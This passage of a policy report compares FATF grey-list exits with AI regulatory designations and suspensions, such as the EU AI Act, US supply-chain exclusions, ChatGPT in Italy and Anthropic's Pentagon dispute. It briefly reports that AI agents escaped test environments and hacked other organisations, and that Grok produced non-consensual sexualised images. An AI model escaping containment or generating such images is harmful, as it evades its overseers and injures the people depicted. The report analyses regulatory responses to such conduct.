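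FATF does not simply target the smallest economies, though. Of the 65, 28 ranked in the bottom half of the world by GDP, so most were presumably in the top half. FATF's size threshold exempts many tiny economies, and the countries left are big enough to matter to banks but not powerful. By mid-2025 FATF had listed 87 countries at least once, according to Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Africa had 12 of the countries then on the two lists, more than any other region.

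Rich countries may be missing because they have better controls, because the tests for listing suit them, or because FATF's members protect one another.

### Better controls or kinder grades?

Rich countries do have better controls by FATF's own grades, but critics dispute the grades too. In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, Littrell (2021) ranked the 106 countries that FATF had evaluated by April 2021. The United States came 77th for its laws and fourth for effectiveness, while Vanuatu came ninth and 102nd. Littrell wrote in a personal capacity but worked at the central bank of The Bahamas, a country FATF once listed as non-cooperative.

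Such gaps can be genuine, since one country may have patchy laws and energetic prosecutors while another copies model laws and never uses them. Littrell therefore ran a regression on 61 countries to test whether a black majority predicted a worse rank after allowing for national income, income per person, small-island status and membership of a group of four rich former colonies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A black majority made no significant difference to the rank for laws. On effectiveness, where assessors have more discretion, it predicted a rank 22 places worse, even after he also allowed for the quality of a country's laws. Being a small island predicted a further drop of 20 places.

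This is a reason to worry about the grades, but it doesn't prove prejudice. Littrell admits that 61 countries is a small sample for so many variables. The regression also has no measure of how well a country's police and courts work, so it can't distinguish biased assessors from weak institutions. The evidence for his claim of a very large bias in favour of the four former colonies is weak too. They ranked about 18 places better on effectiveness than the model predicted, but with only four countries that could be chance.

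Rich countries do less well on tests that don't rely on FATF's assessors. They did worse than developing countries in the shell company experiment. The same researchers later asked banks around the world to open accounts, and Littrell sorted 87 countries into four groups by how often their banks agreed without proper documents. Of FATF's 15 original members, five were in the best group, three in the second, five in the third and two in the worst, which is only slightly better than chance. There is little sign that launderers find rich countries' banks and company agents harder to use, though these countries may well have busier supervisors and prosecutors.

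### Tests that count failures

FATF's referral tests are based on how many things a country does badly, not how much harm each failure does. In 2026 the United States got the lowest grade on two outcomes, far too few for a referral on effectiveness. But a launderer needs only one gap to hide a villa, and a gap in American controls on company ownership can be used to hide far more money than the same gap in Vanuatu. The rules on company ownership are also not among the six core Recommendations.

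FATF's members considered changing this during a review that began in 2019. Some governments proposed that a single low grade should send a FATF member to the review group, a rule that would have sent the United States there in 2016. Britain supported the proposal, but other members blocked it, along with a proposal to add the ownership rules to the core Recommendations. People familiar with the talks said anonymously that the opposition looked self-interested.

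Membership gives less protection once a country has failed the tests. Payment Expert's *Gibraltar and UAE among countries removed from FATF grey list* shows that in February 2024 the list included South Africa and Türkiye, both FATF members, and Bulgaria and Croatia, both in the European Union. FATF members seem to have protected themselves mainly by keeping tests that few of them would fail, which requires no favours in individual cases.

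### The United Arab Emirates

The best-documented claim of favouritism in a single case concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which FATF listed in March 2022. The UAE's action plan required it to prosecute more money laundering, give foreign investigators more help, and get estate agents and other non-financial firms to report more suspicious transactions.

In mid-2023, experts in FATF's review group doubted the reliability of the UAE's information, according to a Politico report relayed in Middle East Eye's *US and EU allies push to get UAE off financial grey list*. Representatives of the United States, Germany, Italy and Greece reportedly refused to address the problem. A Belgian member, Michiel Vervloet, objected to a push to remove the UAE faster without tangible progress, but the others dismissed his concerns. L'Orient Today's *The UAE is trying to improve its financial reputation*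 (2024) adds that assessors had complained that they had to rely on government data they could not verify. This complaint is less damning than it sounds, because every listed country supplies its own evidence.

The UAE both lobbied and reformed. Bloomberg's *UAE Poised to Exit Watchdog's Dirty Money List After Reform Push* (2024) reports that its officials toured important FATF members late in 2023, including the United States, Switzerland and Singapore, to rally support. The government said it had imposed $68 million in fines in ten months, more than three times as much as a year earlier. It also handed over a trader whom Denmark accused of a $1.3 billion fraud. Inspectors visited in January 2024, and FATF removed the country on 23 February, after 23 months on the list. That was quick, though Algeria later took only 20 months.

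David Lewis, FATF's former executive secretary, told Bloomberg it would be "unheard of" for a country to get that far and stay on the list. If allies helped the UAE, their help probably mattered most when the review group approved the visit. L'Orient Today's account suggests a possible motive for European governments, which wanted Gulf energy after Russia invaded Ukraine, but nobody has produced evidence of a bargain. On the day of the delisting, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and companies based in the UAE.

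In *Unfinished business* (2024), the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International compared the UAE's results with its action plan and found no public data to confirm FATF's finding that prosecutions had increased. In 2022 the UAE's financial intelligence unit sent investigators only 12 cases involving the proceeds of foreign crimes. Of 100 politically exposed people (officials, politicians and others close to power) named in a 2018 leak of Dubai property records, at least 58 still owned property there. In 2023 the UAE refused to extradite the Gupta brothers, whom South Africa accuses of corruption central to state capture. They deny wrongdoing.

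One of the organisation's criticisms is weaker. It called the rise in suspicious transaction reports from non-financial firms, from 366 in 2021 to 1,076 in 2022, hardly impressive because property deals had nearly doubled. But the reports grew faster than the deals, nearly tripling. The organisation's statistics on reports and referrals also stop more than a year before the inspectors' visit.

### A second list and a second decision

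European banks must run extra checks on customers from countries on the EU's own high-risk list. In March 2024 the European Commission proposed removing the UAE, Barbados, Gibraltar, Panama and Uganda from the list. The European Parliament blocked the change that April by 490 votes to 64, with 56 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Identifying high-risk third countries with strategic deficiencies* (2024).

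The European Parliament's resolution, *Objection to a delegated act* (2024), called the UAE's improvements "undeniable" but asked for a more thorough assessment, given how much business Europe does there. It also cited evidence that companies in the UAE helped Russia evade sanctions and laundered the proceeds of Sudanese gold. Much of this lay outside FATF's action plan. A country can complete every item on a money laundering plan while its traders ship banned technology to Russia, so Parliament and FATF could disagree even if both read the evidence correctly.

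Parliament had to accept or reject the whole package, so Barbados and Uganda also stayed on the EU list, although the resolution contained no criticism of either. If an AI regulator used one decision to release several developers from designation, an objection to one developer could likewise keep the others designated.

The Commission tried again in June 2025, reporting "some progress" on judicial and police cooperation and a list of commitments from the UAE. Transparency International EU's *Appeal to object to the Commission's Delegated Regulation* (2025) objected that the commitments were vague, that the UAE had fulfilled only one extradition request during its talks with the EU, and that the EU had just opened trade negotiations with it. Meanwhile, the Commission was adding Algeria and Angola to the list despite their own commitments and early progress. This time Parliament let the package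 through on 9 July, when none of four motions against it won enough votes, according to Damiani's *European Parliament does not reject update of list of high-risk countries*. The UAE's removal from the EU list came more than 16 months after FATF's decision.

The UAE's laws are no longer the main issue. Kroll's *The UAE’s Investment in Financial Integrity* reports passing grades on 39 of the 40 Recommendations. The evidence fits a country that made real improvements and had powerful allies who didn't want to look closely at the rest of its record. Outsiders can't tell whether FATF would have released a country with the same record but no such allies. Emirates 24|7's *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026) reports that a new evaluation of the UAE was in progress in June 2026. The effectiveness grades from that evaluation will be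 a better test of the reforms than the delisting was.

### Rivals and allies

Pakistan's supporters make the opposite complaint, that a rival kept a deserving country on the list. *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, a commentary by Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, describes India, a FATF member, pushing hard against Pakistan's removal. Pakistan, which is not a member, had reportedly hired lobbyists to win over the Trump administration. Turkey was reportedly the only member to back Pakistan's removal.

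At that point, however, Pakistan had addressed only 21 of its 27 action items, so it did not qualify to leave regardless of what India did. Pakistan's eventual exit is a better test, because FATF removed it from the grey list four months after it had completed all its action items, while India was still a member. India may have made reviewers more demanding along the way, but it did not delay the final exit.

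Russia shows how hard it can be to list a country that has allies. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and FATF (2026) still shows it as suspended. But Russia is on neither FATF's grey list nor its black list, although Ukraine and other countries have repeatedly asked for it to be listed (*EU Adds Russia to AML Watchlist*, 2025). Brazil, India, China and South Africa resisted a listing, according to a Politico report cited in RBC-Ukraine's *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering* (2025).

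There is a reasonable case for treating the two decisions separately, because listing is supposed to follow from weak financial controls, and invading a neighbour doesn't make a country's bank supervision worse. But the European Commission found that Russia's controls fell short of FATF's standards in several key areas, according to OSW's *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025). The Commission put Russia on the EU list in December 2025. The EU is not neutral about Russia either, so the different outcomes may be due as much to who took part in each decision as to the evidence.

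### What consensus does to credibility

Because FATF decides by consensus, a small group can hold up an exit that a country has earned. Bloomberg's sources said a few opposing members could keep a country on the list. The Belgian objection suggests that one objector may not be enough. Allies can also help a country leave before it has fully earned its exit if they win over the joint group early, because a lone sceptic in the plenary then has little chance of stopping it.

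Outsiders can seldom tell when either has happened, because members deliberate in private. The secrecy hurts honest countries too. Uganda and Barbados left the grey list on the same day as the UAE, and a bank that suspects a political deal behind one removal has reason to doubt the others. Secrecy also lets a government that belongs on the list tell its voters that a hostile neighbour put it there.

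### Did the 2024 criteria make listing fairer?

FATF presented its October 2024 criteria as a way to relieve pressure on the least developed countries and concentrate on those that pose greater risks. According to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Keatinge thought the criteria were intended to match scrutiny to risk, but he also wanted FATF to apply higher standards to the international financial centres that still facilitate illicit flows.

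His criticism is fair. The new priorities affect only countries that have already failed the referral tests, and a financial centre with one or two very damaging gaps can still pass those tests. Small islands did especially badly in Littrell's regression, but the wealthy ones gain nothing from the reform because their high incomes now give most of them priority for review. The reform will probably make the list less unfair to the poorest countries without adding many rich ones.

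### Arguing without an appeal

Before FATF decides, a country can comment on its draft action plan, dispute a proposed rating face to face and submit written comments when reviewers disagree. If it loses, it cannot appeal to an independent body under FATF's procedures. It can only bring new evidence to the same reviewers at a later meeting. A court would have little to annul, since FATF's listings are not binding legal acts.

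Members at least sit in the plenary that decides on listing and delisting. Even during evaluations, according to Littrell, non-members typically don't see the changes that the secretariat and plenary make to their grades until those changes are final. A government that thinks FATF has treated it unfairly is therefore left with diplomacy, which the countries with the most money and allies are best placed to use.

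## What ways out do existing AI designations offer in law?

A country that loses an argument at FATF cannot appeal, but its action plan lists what it must fix. AI developers, by contrast, can often challenge a designation in court, but few of the laws behind these designations specify what would end one.

### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.

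The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer can ask for a reassessment from six months after the decision, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model, and it has no deadline. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

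Because the reasons must be new, a developer can't use this route to argue that the original decision was wrong. It has to make that argument in the EU's courts, normally within two months. If it waits for the reassessment window, it will miss the court deadline by about four months.

A model's standing on some of the criteria, such as reach, can change after designation. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Suppose the European Commission designates a model in March 2027, mainly because 14,000 European businesses use it. By September, most of them have moved to newer models and only 5,000 remain. The developer can now submit this drop as a new reason, though the Commission could take two months or two years to answer. The developer could also limit what the model can do, since the Commission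 advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. Better safeguards would help much less, because the criteria mostly concern what a model can do and how widely people use it.

The right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission itself designated. If a model enters the category through the computing threshold, the law expressly allows the developer to object only when it notifies the Commission. The computing used in training can't go down afterwards, so the model could in principle stay in the category long after its abilities had become ordinary.

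### Commitments, restrictions and recalls

The Commission can also act against a developer's conduct or a particular danger. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three types of measure:

- The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its general duties, such as documentation and copyright policy.
- It can demand steps to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
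- It can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The article calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where a company under investigation can offer to change its behaviour.

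Binding commitments are the nearest thing in AI law to a FATF action plan. But the Commission can close a case as soon as the developer has promised to act, while FATF releases a country after it has carried out its reforms and inspectors have visited. The effectiveness of the commitments therefore depends on what the Commission checks later.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission reopen closed proceedings for a fine if measures prove ineffective, the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or the model's risks change significantly. Ineffectiveness is the most useful of these grounds against box-ticking, because a developer can fully keep weak commitments. But the drafting of this ground is unclear. It covers measures "requested" under the paragraph on commitments, and that paragraph doesn't provide for any requests.

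The Commission has strong powers to check a developer's claims. It can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the tests, which makes it harder to prepare for them. FATF's inspectors have no comparable powers. But no rule requires the Commission to use these powers before it accepts commitments or closes a case.

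Article 93 also sets no conditions for bringing a model back after a restriction or recall. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. The regulation sets no time limit on this measure either.

The Act gives developers a chance to respond. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents behind them. For measures under Article 93, the Act draws on EU product-safety law, which requires the authority to state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply.

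### Four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that summer, postponed other parts of the Act but left Articles 52 and 93 unchanged.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 developers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. The office prefers to start assessing compliance through informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to keep its formal powers in reserve, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

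The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. In September a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to recall models and warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

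By 6 December the Commission had gone no further than these requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. It is too early to know how the Commission will treat a developer that offers commitments, or how strictly it will check those commitments.

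An open letter summarised by Uuk urges EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

### Exclusion from US government contracts

Two American procurement laws let officials keep a supplier out of government contracts because of "supply chain risk", roughly the danger that an adversary could use a product for sabotage or spying. Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the Pentagon involves both laws. Neither creates a public list of unsafe companies. An exclusion applies to particular purchases or classes of purchase, so a label for a whole company may be broader than the legal decision behind it.

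The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the Department of Defense and its national security systems. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, before excluding a supplier, a department head must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This determination can be classified. The department must notify Congress, but it does not have to warn the supplier, let it respond or ever review the decision. If the supplier later offers a less intrusive solution, such as running its model on the department's own computers, the department has no duty to consider it.

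The department can also withhold its reasons. If it does, the law bars bid protests and federal court review of action taken under that authority. It is debatable whether this bar covers the exclusion itself or only the decision to withhold reasons. Either way, a supplier that doesn't know why it was excluded will struggle to fix the problem.

The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*), applies across the executive branch and gives suppliers more protection. To exclude a supplier, an agency needs a joint recommendation from its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. It must then notify the supplier and explain the basis as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to object. In an urgent case, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards. The agency head must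 review all exclusions every year and amend them where appropriate.

The U.S. *SECURE Technology Act*, which created this power in 2018, also lets an excluded supplier petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, lacks substantial support or did not follow the required procedure. The government can show the judges classified evidence without showing it to the supplier.

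The same Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend government-wide exclusions. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the council's notice to a supplier should describe, where practicable, steps that might lead the council to withdraw its recommendation. The council alone decides what is practicable, and no court can review that decision. Even so, this is the only provision in these procurement laws that calls for officials to tell a supplier how to solve the problem.

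### The Entity List

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with technology under American control, such as advanced chips, and Commerce often presumes that it will refuse one. Listing does not restrict what the company can sell. In January 2025 Commerce added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. In giving that reason, Commerce did not accuse Zhipu of breaking any rule, and it did not publish any steps that would get the company off the list.

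Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decide who is listed. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any one agency can keep a developer on the list. FATF, by contrast, requires consensus both to add a country and to remove one.

A listed company can write to the committee and ask for removal. Members are supposed to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, but they can unanimously agree to postpone. The company has no administrative appeal against Commerce's answer, and export-control law also bars most ordinary court review. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that Commerce had clearly exceeded its legal powers.

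Companies do get off the list, though. Commerce removed the Canadian network company Sandvine in October 2024, eight months after listing it for helping governments censor the internet. Sandvine had changed its leadership and begun to leave authoritarian markets. It was able to fix the problem and Commerce was willing to accept the fix, though the regulations guaranteed neither. Zhipu can't expect the same treatment if the real objection is to the Chinese government's use of its research.

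### Penalties without a designation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't provide for designation. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

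A penalty case ends once the developer pays. But payment doesn't prove that the developer has fixed anything, and its customers get no official notice when it fixes the problem.

### Comparing the exits

The table leaves out the two state laws because they have no designation to end. "Deadline" means a deadline for deciding on release.

| Regime | States the grounds? | Specifies remedies? | Deadline | Who verifies | Appeal |
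|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF grey list | Yes, publicly | Yes, in the action plan | None, but FATF meets three times a year | FATF team, on site | None |
| EU systemic-risk designation | Yes | No | None | Commission | EU courts |
| EU measures and commitments | Yes | Yes, except for bringing back a withdrawn model | None | Commission or its experts | EU courts |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Department can withhold them | No | None | Nobody named | Restricted if the department withholds its reasons |
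| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Yes, as far as security allows | No | None, but yearly review | The agency | Federal appeals court |
| Security council exclusions | Yes, as far as security allows | Sometimes | None, but yearly review | The department that issued the order | Federal appeals court |
| Entity List | Briefly | No | 30 days from circulation, can be postponed | Interagency committee | None within Commerce, very little in court |

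The right to appeal does not make up for missing remedies. A court can strike down an exclusion if the agency ignored its own procedure, but the agency can then follow the procedure and exclude the developer again. A court also won't design a safety programme and promise to release the developer in return for completing it. An appeal helps a developer that should never have been designated, but one that was rightly designated and has since reformed needs somebody to examine the reforms.

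Most of the security regimes don't specify remedies, sometimes because none exists or because describing the concern in detail could expose intelligence sources. But these laws also cover concerns that a developer could fix, such as who can update a model after delivery, and such a developer may get no more guidance than one whose problem has no solution.

None of the regimes guarantees a prompt answer. The Entity List comes closest, but its 30-day period begins only when the chair circulates the proposal, and a request can wait before that happens. Yearly review under the procurement law is more dependable because it is required whether or not the supplier asks, though an agency can comply by rereading its old file and changing nothing.

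Written rules are also a poor guide to how long a restriction will last. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). It had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). No country has left the grey list nearly that fast, even though FATF's exit path is much more detailed. Where the rules don't specify how a developer is released, officials can release it as quickly as they like or keep it waiting indefinitely.

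## What happened when AI developers were suspended or designated?

Italian officials specified what OpenAI had to do to be released, and ChatGPT returned four weeks after it went offline there. Other authorities have been vaguer. The Pentagon offered to end its dispute with Anthropic if the company accepted a contract term.

### ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for Italian users.

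In mid-April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how and why it used personal data
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
- let people object to the use of their data and have false information corrected or erased, even if they had never used ChatGPT
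- ask users their age before letting them in

Two other conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by mid-May and submit a plan for a stronger age check that would be working by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had put up the notice, the forms and a screen asking for the user's age. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements in the model's answers, so it offered to erase the data instead, and the Garante let the service return on that basis. Anyone could verify most of this by opening the website, but it was much harder to find out how many children entered a false date of birth.

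The model itself hardly changed, and it continued to generate false claims about people. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children.

After allowing ChatGPT to return, the Garante continued to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to check ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. ChatGPT was able to return to Italy almost three years before that ruling because the Garante had kept the exit conditions separate from the penalty.

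### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder measure against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, recommending that it suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek did so in Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. DeepSeek had acknowledged launching in South Korea without paying enough attention to the country's privacy law.

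In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It had also passed the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told it to delete the prompts it had passed on, establish a lawful basis for sending data abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean.

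Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. One change was that the app no longer sent prompts to Volcano Engine. An investigator can partly check this by watching where the app sends its traffic. It is far harder to confirm that a company in Beijing has deleted its copies, and a Korean regulator cannot easily send inspectors there.

DeepSeek's release covered only privacy. Several South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their work computers over security concerns, and a better privacy policy gave them no reason to lift the blocks.

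### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day.

Malaysia's communications regulator had already written to X and xAI to demand effective safeguards. It found their answers insufficient because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse after it happened. The regulator announced that the block would last until the companies put effective safeguards in place. This condition concerned the product, but the public announcement did not define "effective".

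In mid-January X announced technical limits to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying X had introduced the required safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent its government a letter describing the steps the company had taken. The Indonesian ministry called the return conditional and said it would keep testing the measures and block Grok again if it found further violations.

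Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking it to sexualise them, sometimes adding that the person had not agreed. In two rounds of tests, in the middle and at the end of January, Grok complied with most of the requests. The tests show that X's announcement was poor evidence of what Grok would refuse to do. They do not prove that the safeguards failed in Malaysia and Indonesia, where X may have applied stricter limits.

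### Cruise in California

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the two permits that let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run driverless cars in the state. Three weeks earlier in San Francisco, a car with a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

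The DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise's first account of the crash left out the dragging, but Cruise disputed that it had left this out.

The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction", as techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023) reported. Cruise could still test its cars with human safety drivers. The DMV's announcement did not describe the steps, so outsiders could not judge how close Cruise was to completing them.

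Cruise changed its product quickly, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to update the software that had made the robotaxi pull over after the crash. But a software update could not resolve the charge that the company had misled its regulator. A year later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California.

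Cruise's failure to return is weak evidence about whether the DMV's conditions were too hard. The company also faced federal investigations, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and its owner had been spending heavily on it. A developer can run out of money or patience before it completes an exit path, even a reasonable one.

### Waymo's second suspension

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had already fixed its problem once before the DMV acted against it. Its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in spring 2026, six times in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, but the company paused freeway rides only after the San Francisco incidents.

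In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 robotaxis running its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), a car might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second fault is harder to test for because it appears only when a construction zone and another hazard occur together.

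Waymo had no finished remedy when it announced the recall. In the recall letter published by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the company promised software that would detect construction zones and keep its cars out of them. Until that software was ready, it would restrict freeway driving. Freeway rides resumed in late July, after Waymo said it had updated the software and made other improvements. It is unclear how thoroughly the DMV tested those changes before the cars returned to freeways.

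The fix failed after about three and a half months. In the second week of November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another seemed to try to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, the DMV's spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the cars hit nothing.

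On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it voluntarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its corrective actions are effective. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. The DMV will review the evidence and keep the restriction in place if it finds remaining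 deficiencies.

This condition requires results, so Waymo can't satisfy it by writing a new policy on construction zones or even by installing new software, since the July update evidently did not solve the problem. The DMV has not announced how much evidence it wants, so outsiders do not know whether, for example, a million simulated miles or several months of freeway driving with an employee ready to take the wheel would be enough. The DMV has not set a date for its decision either.

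### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for classified work under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

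Each side had a serious argument. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the department. His officials also feared Claude might not work when they needed it. They cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and a report that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

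On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats Anthropic's account of this meeting as undisputed.

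It was therefore clear before the designation began that Anthropic could avoid it by agreeing to the contract term. The government did not offer a safety test or security improvement as an alternative. This reverses the usual relationship between a regulator and a developer, because the government was asking Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and added, "This decision is final." His formal designation followed on 3 March, under the two procurement laws that let officials exclude a supplier. The notice gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the company at first had to argue without seeing the determination behind the exclusion.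 It did not receive that document until 19 March, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

The formal decision was much narrower than the announcements. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the decision kept Claude out of certain Pentagon purchases, and the Justice Department later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. But agencies had started to drop Claude within hours of the president's post, including some with no role in defence, such as the housing finance regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

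Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. His email suggests an agreement could still have ended the dispute, but no official had promised in writing to withdraw the designation if Anthropic signed.

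### The August ruling

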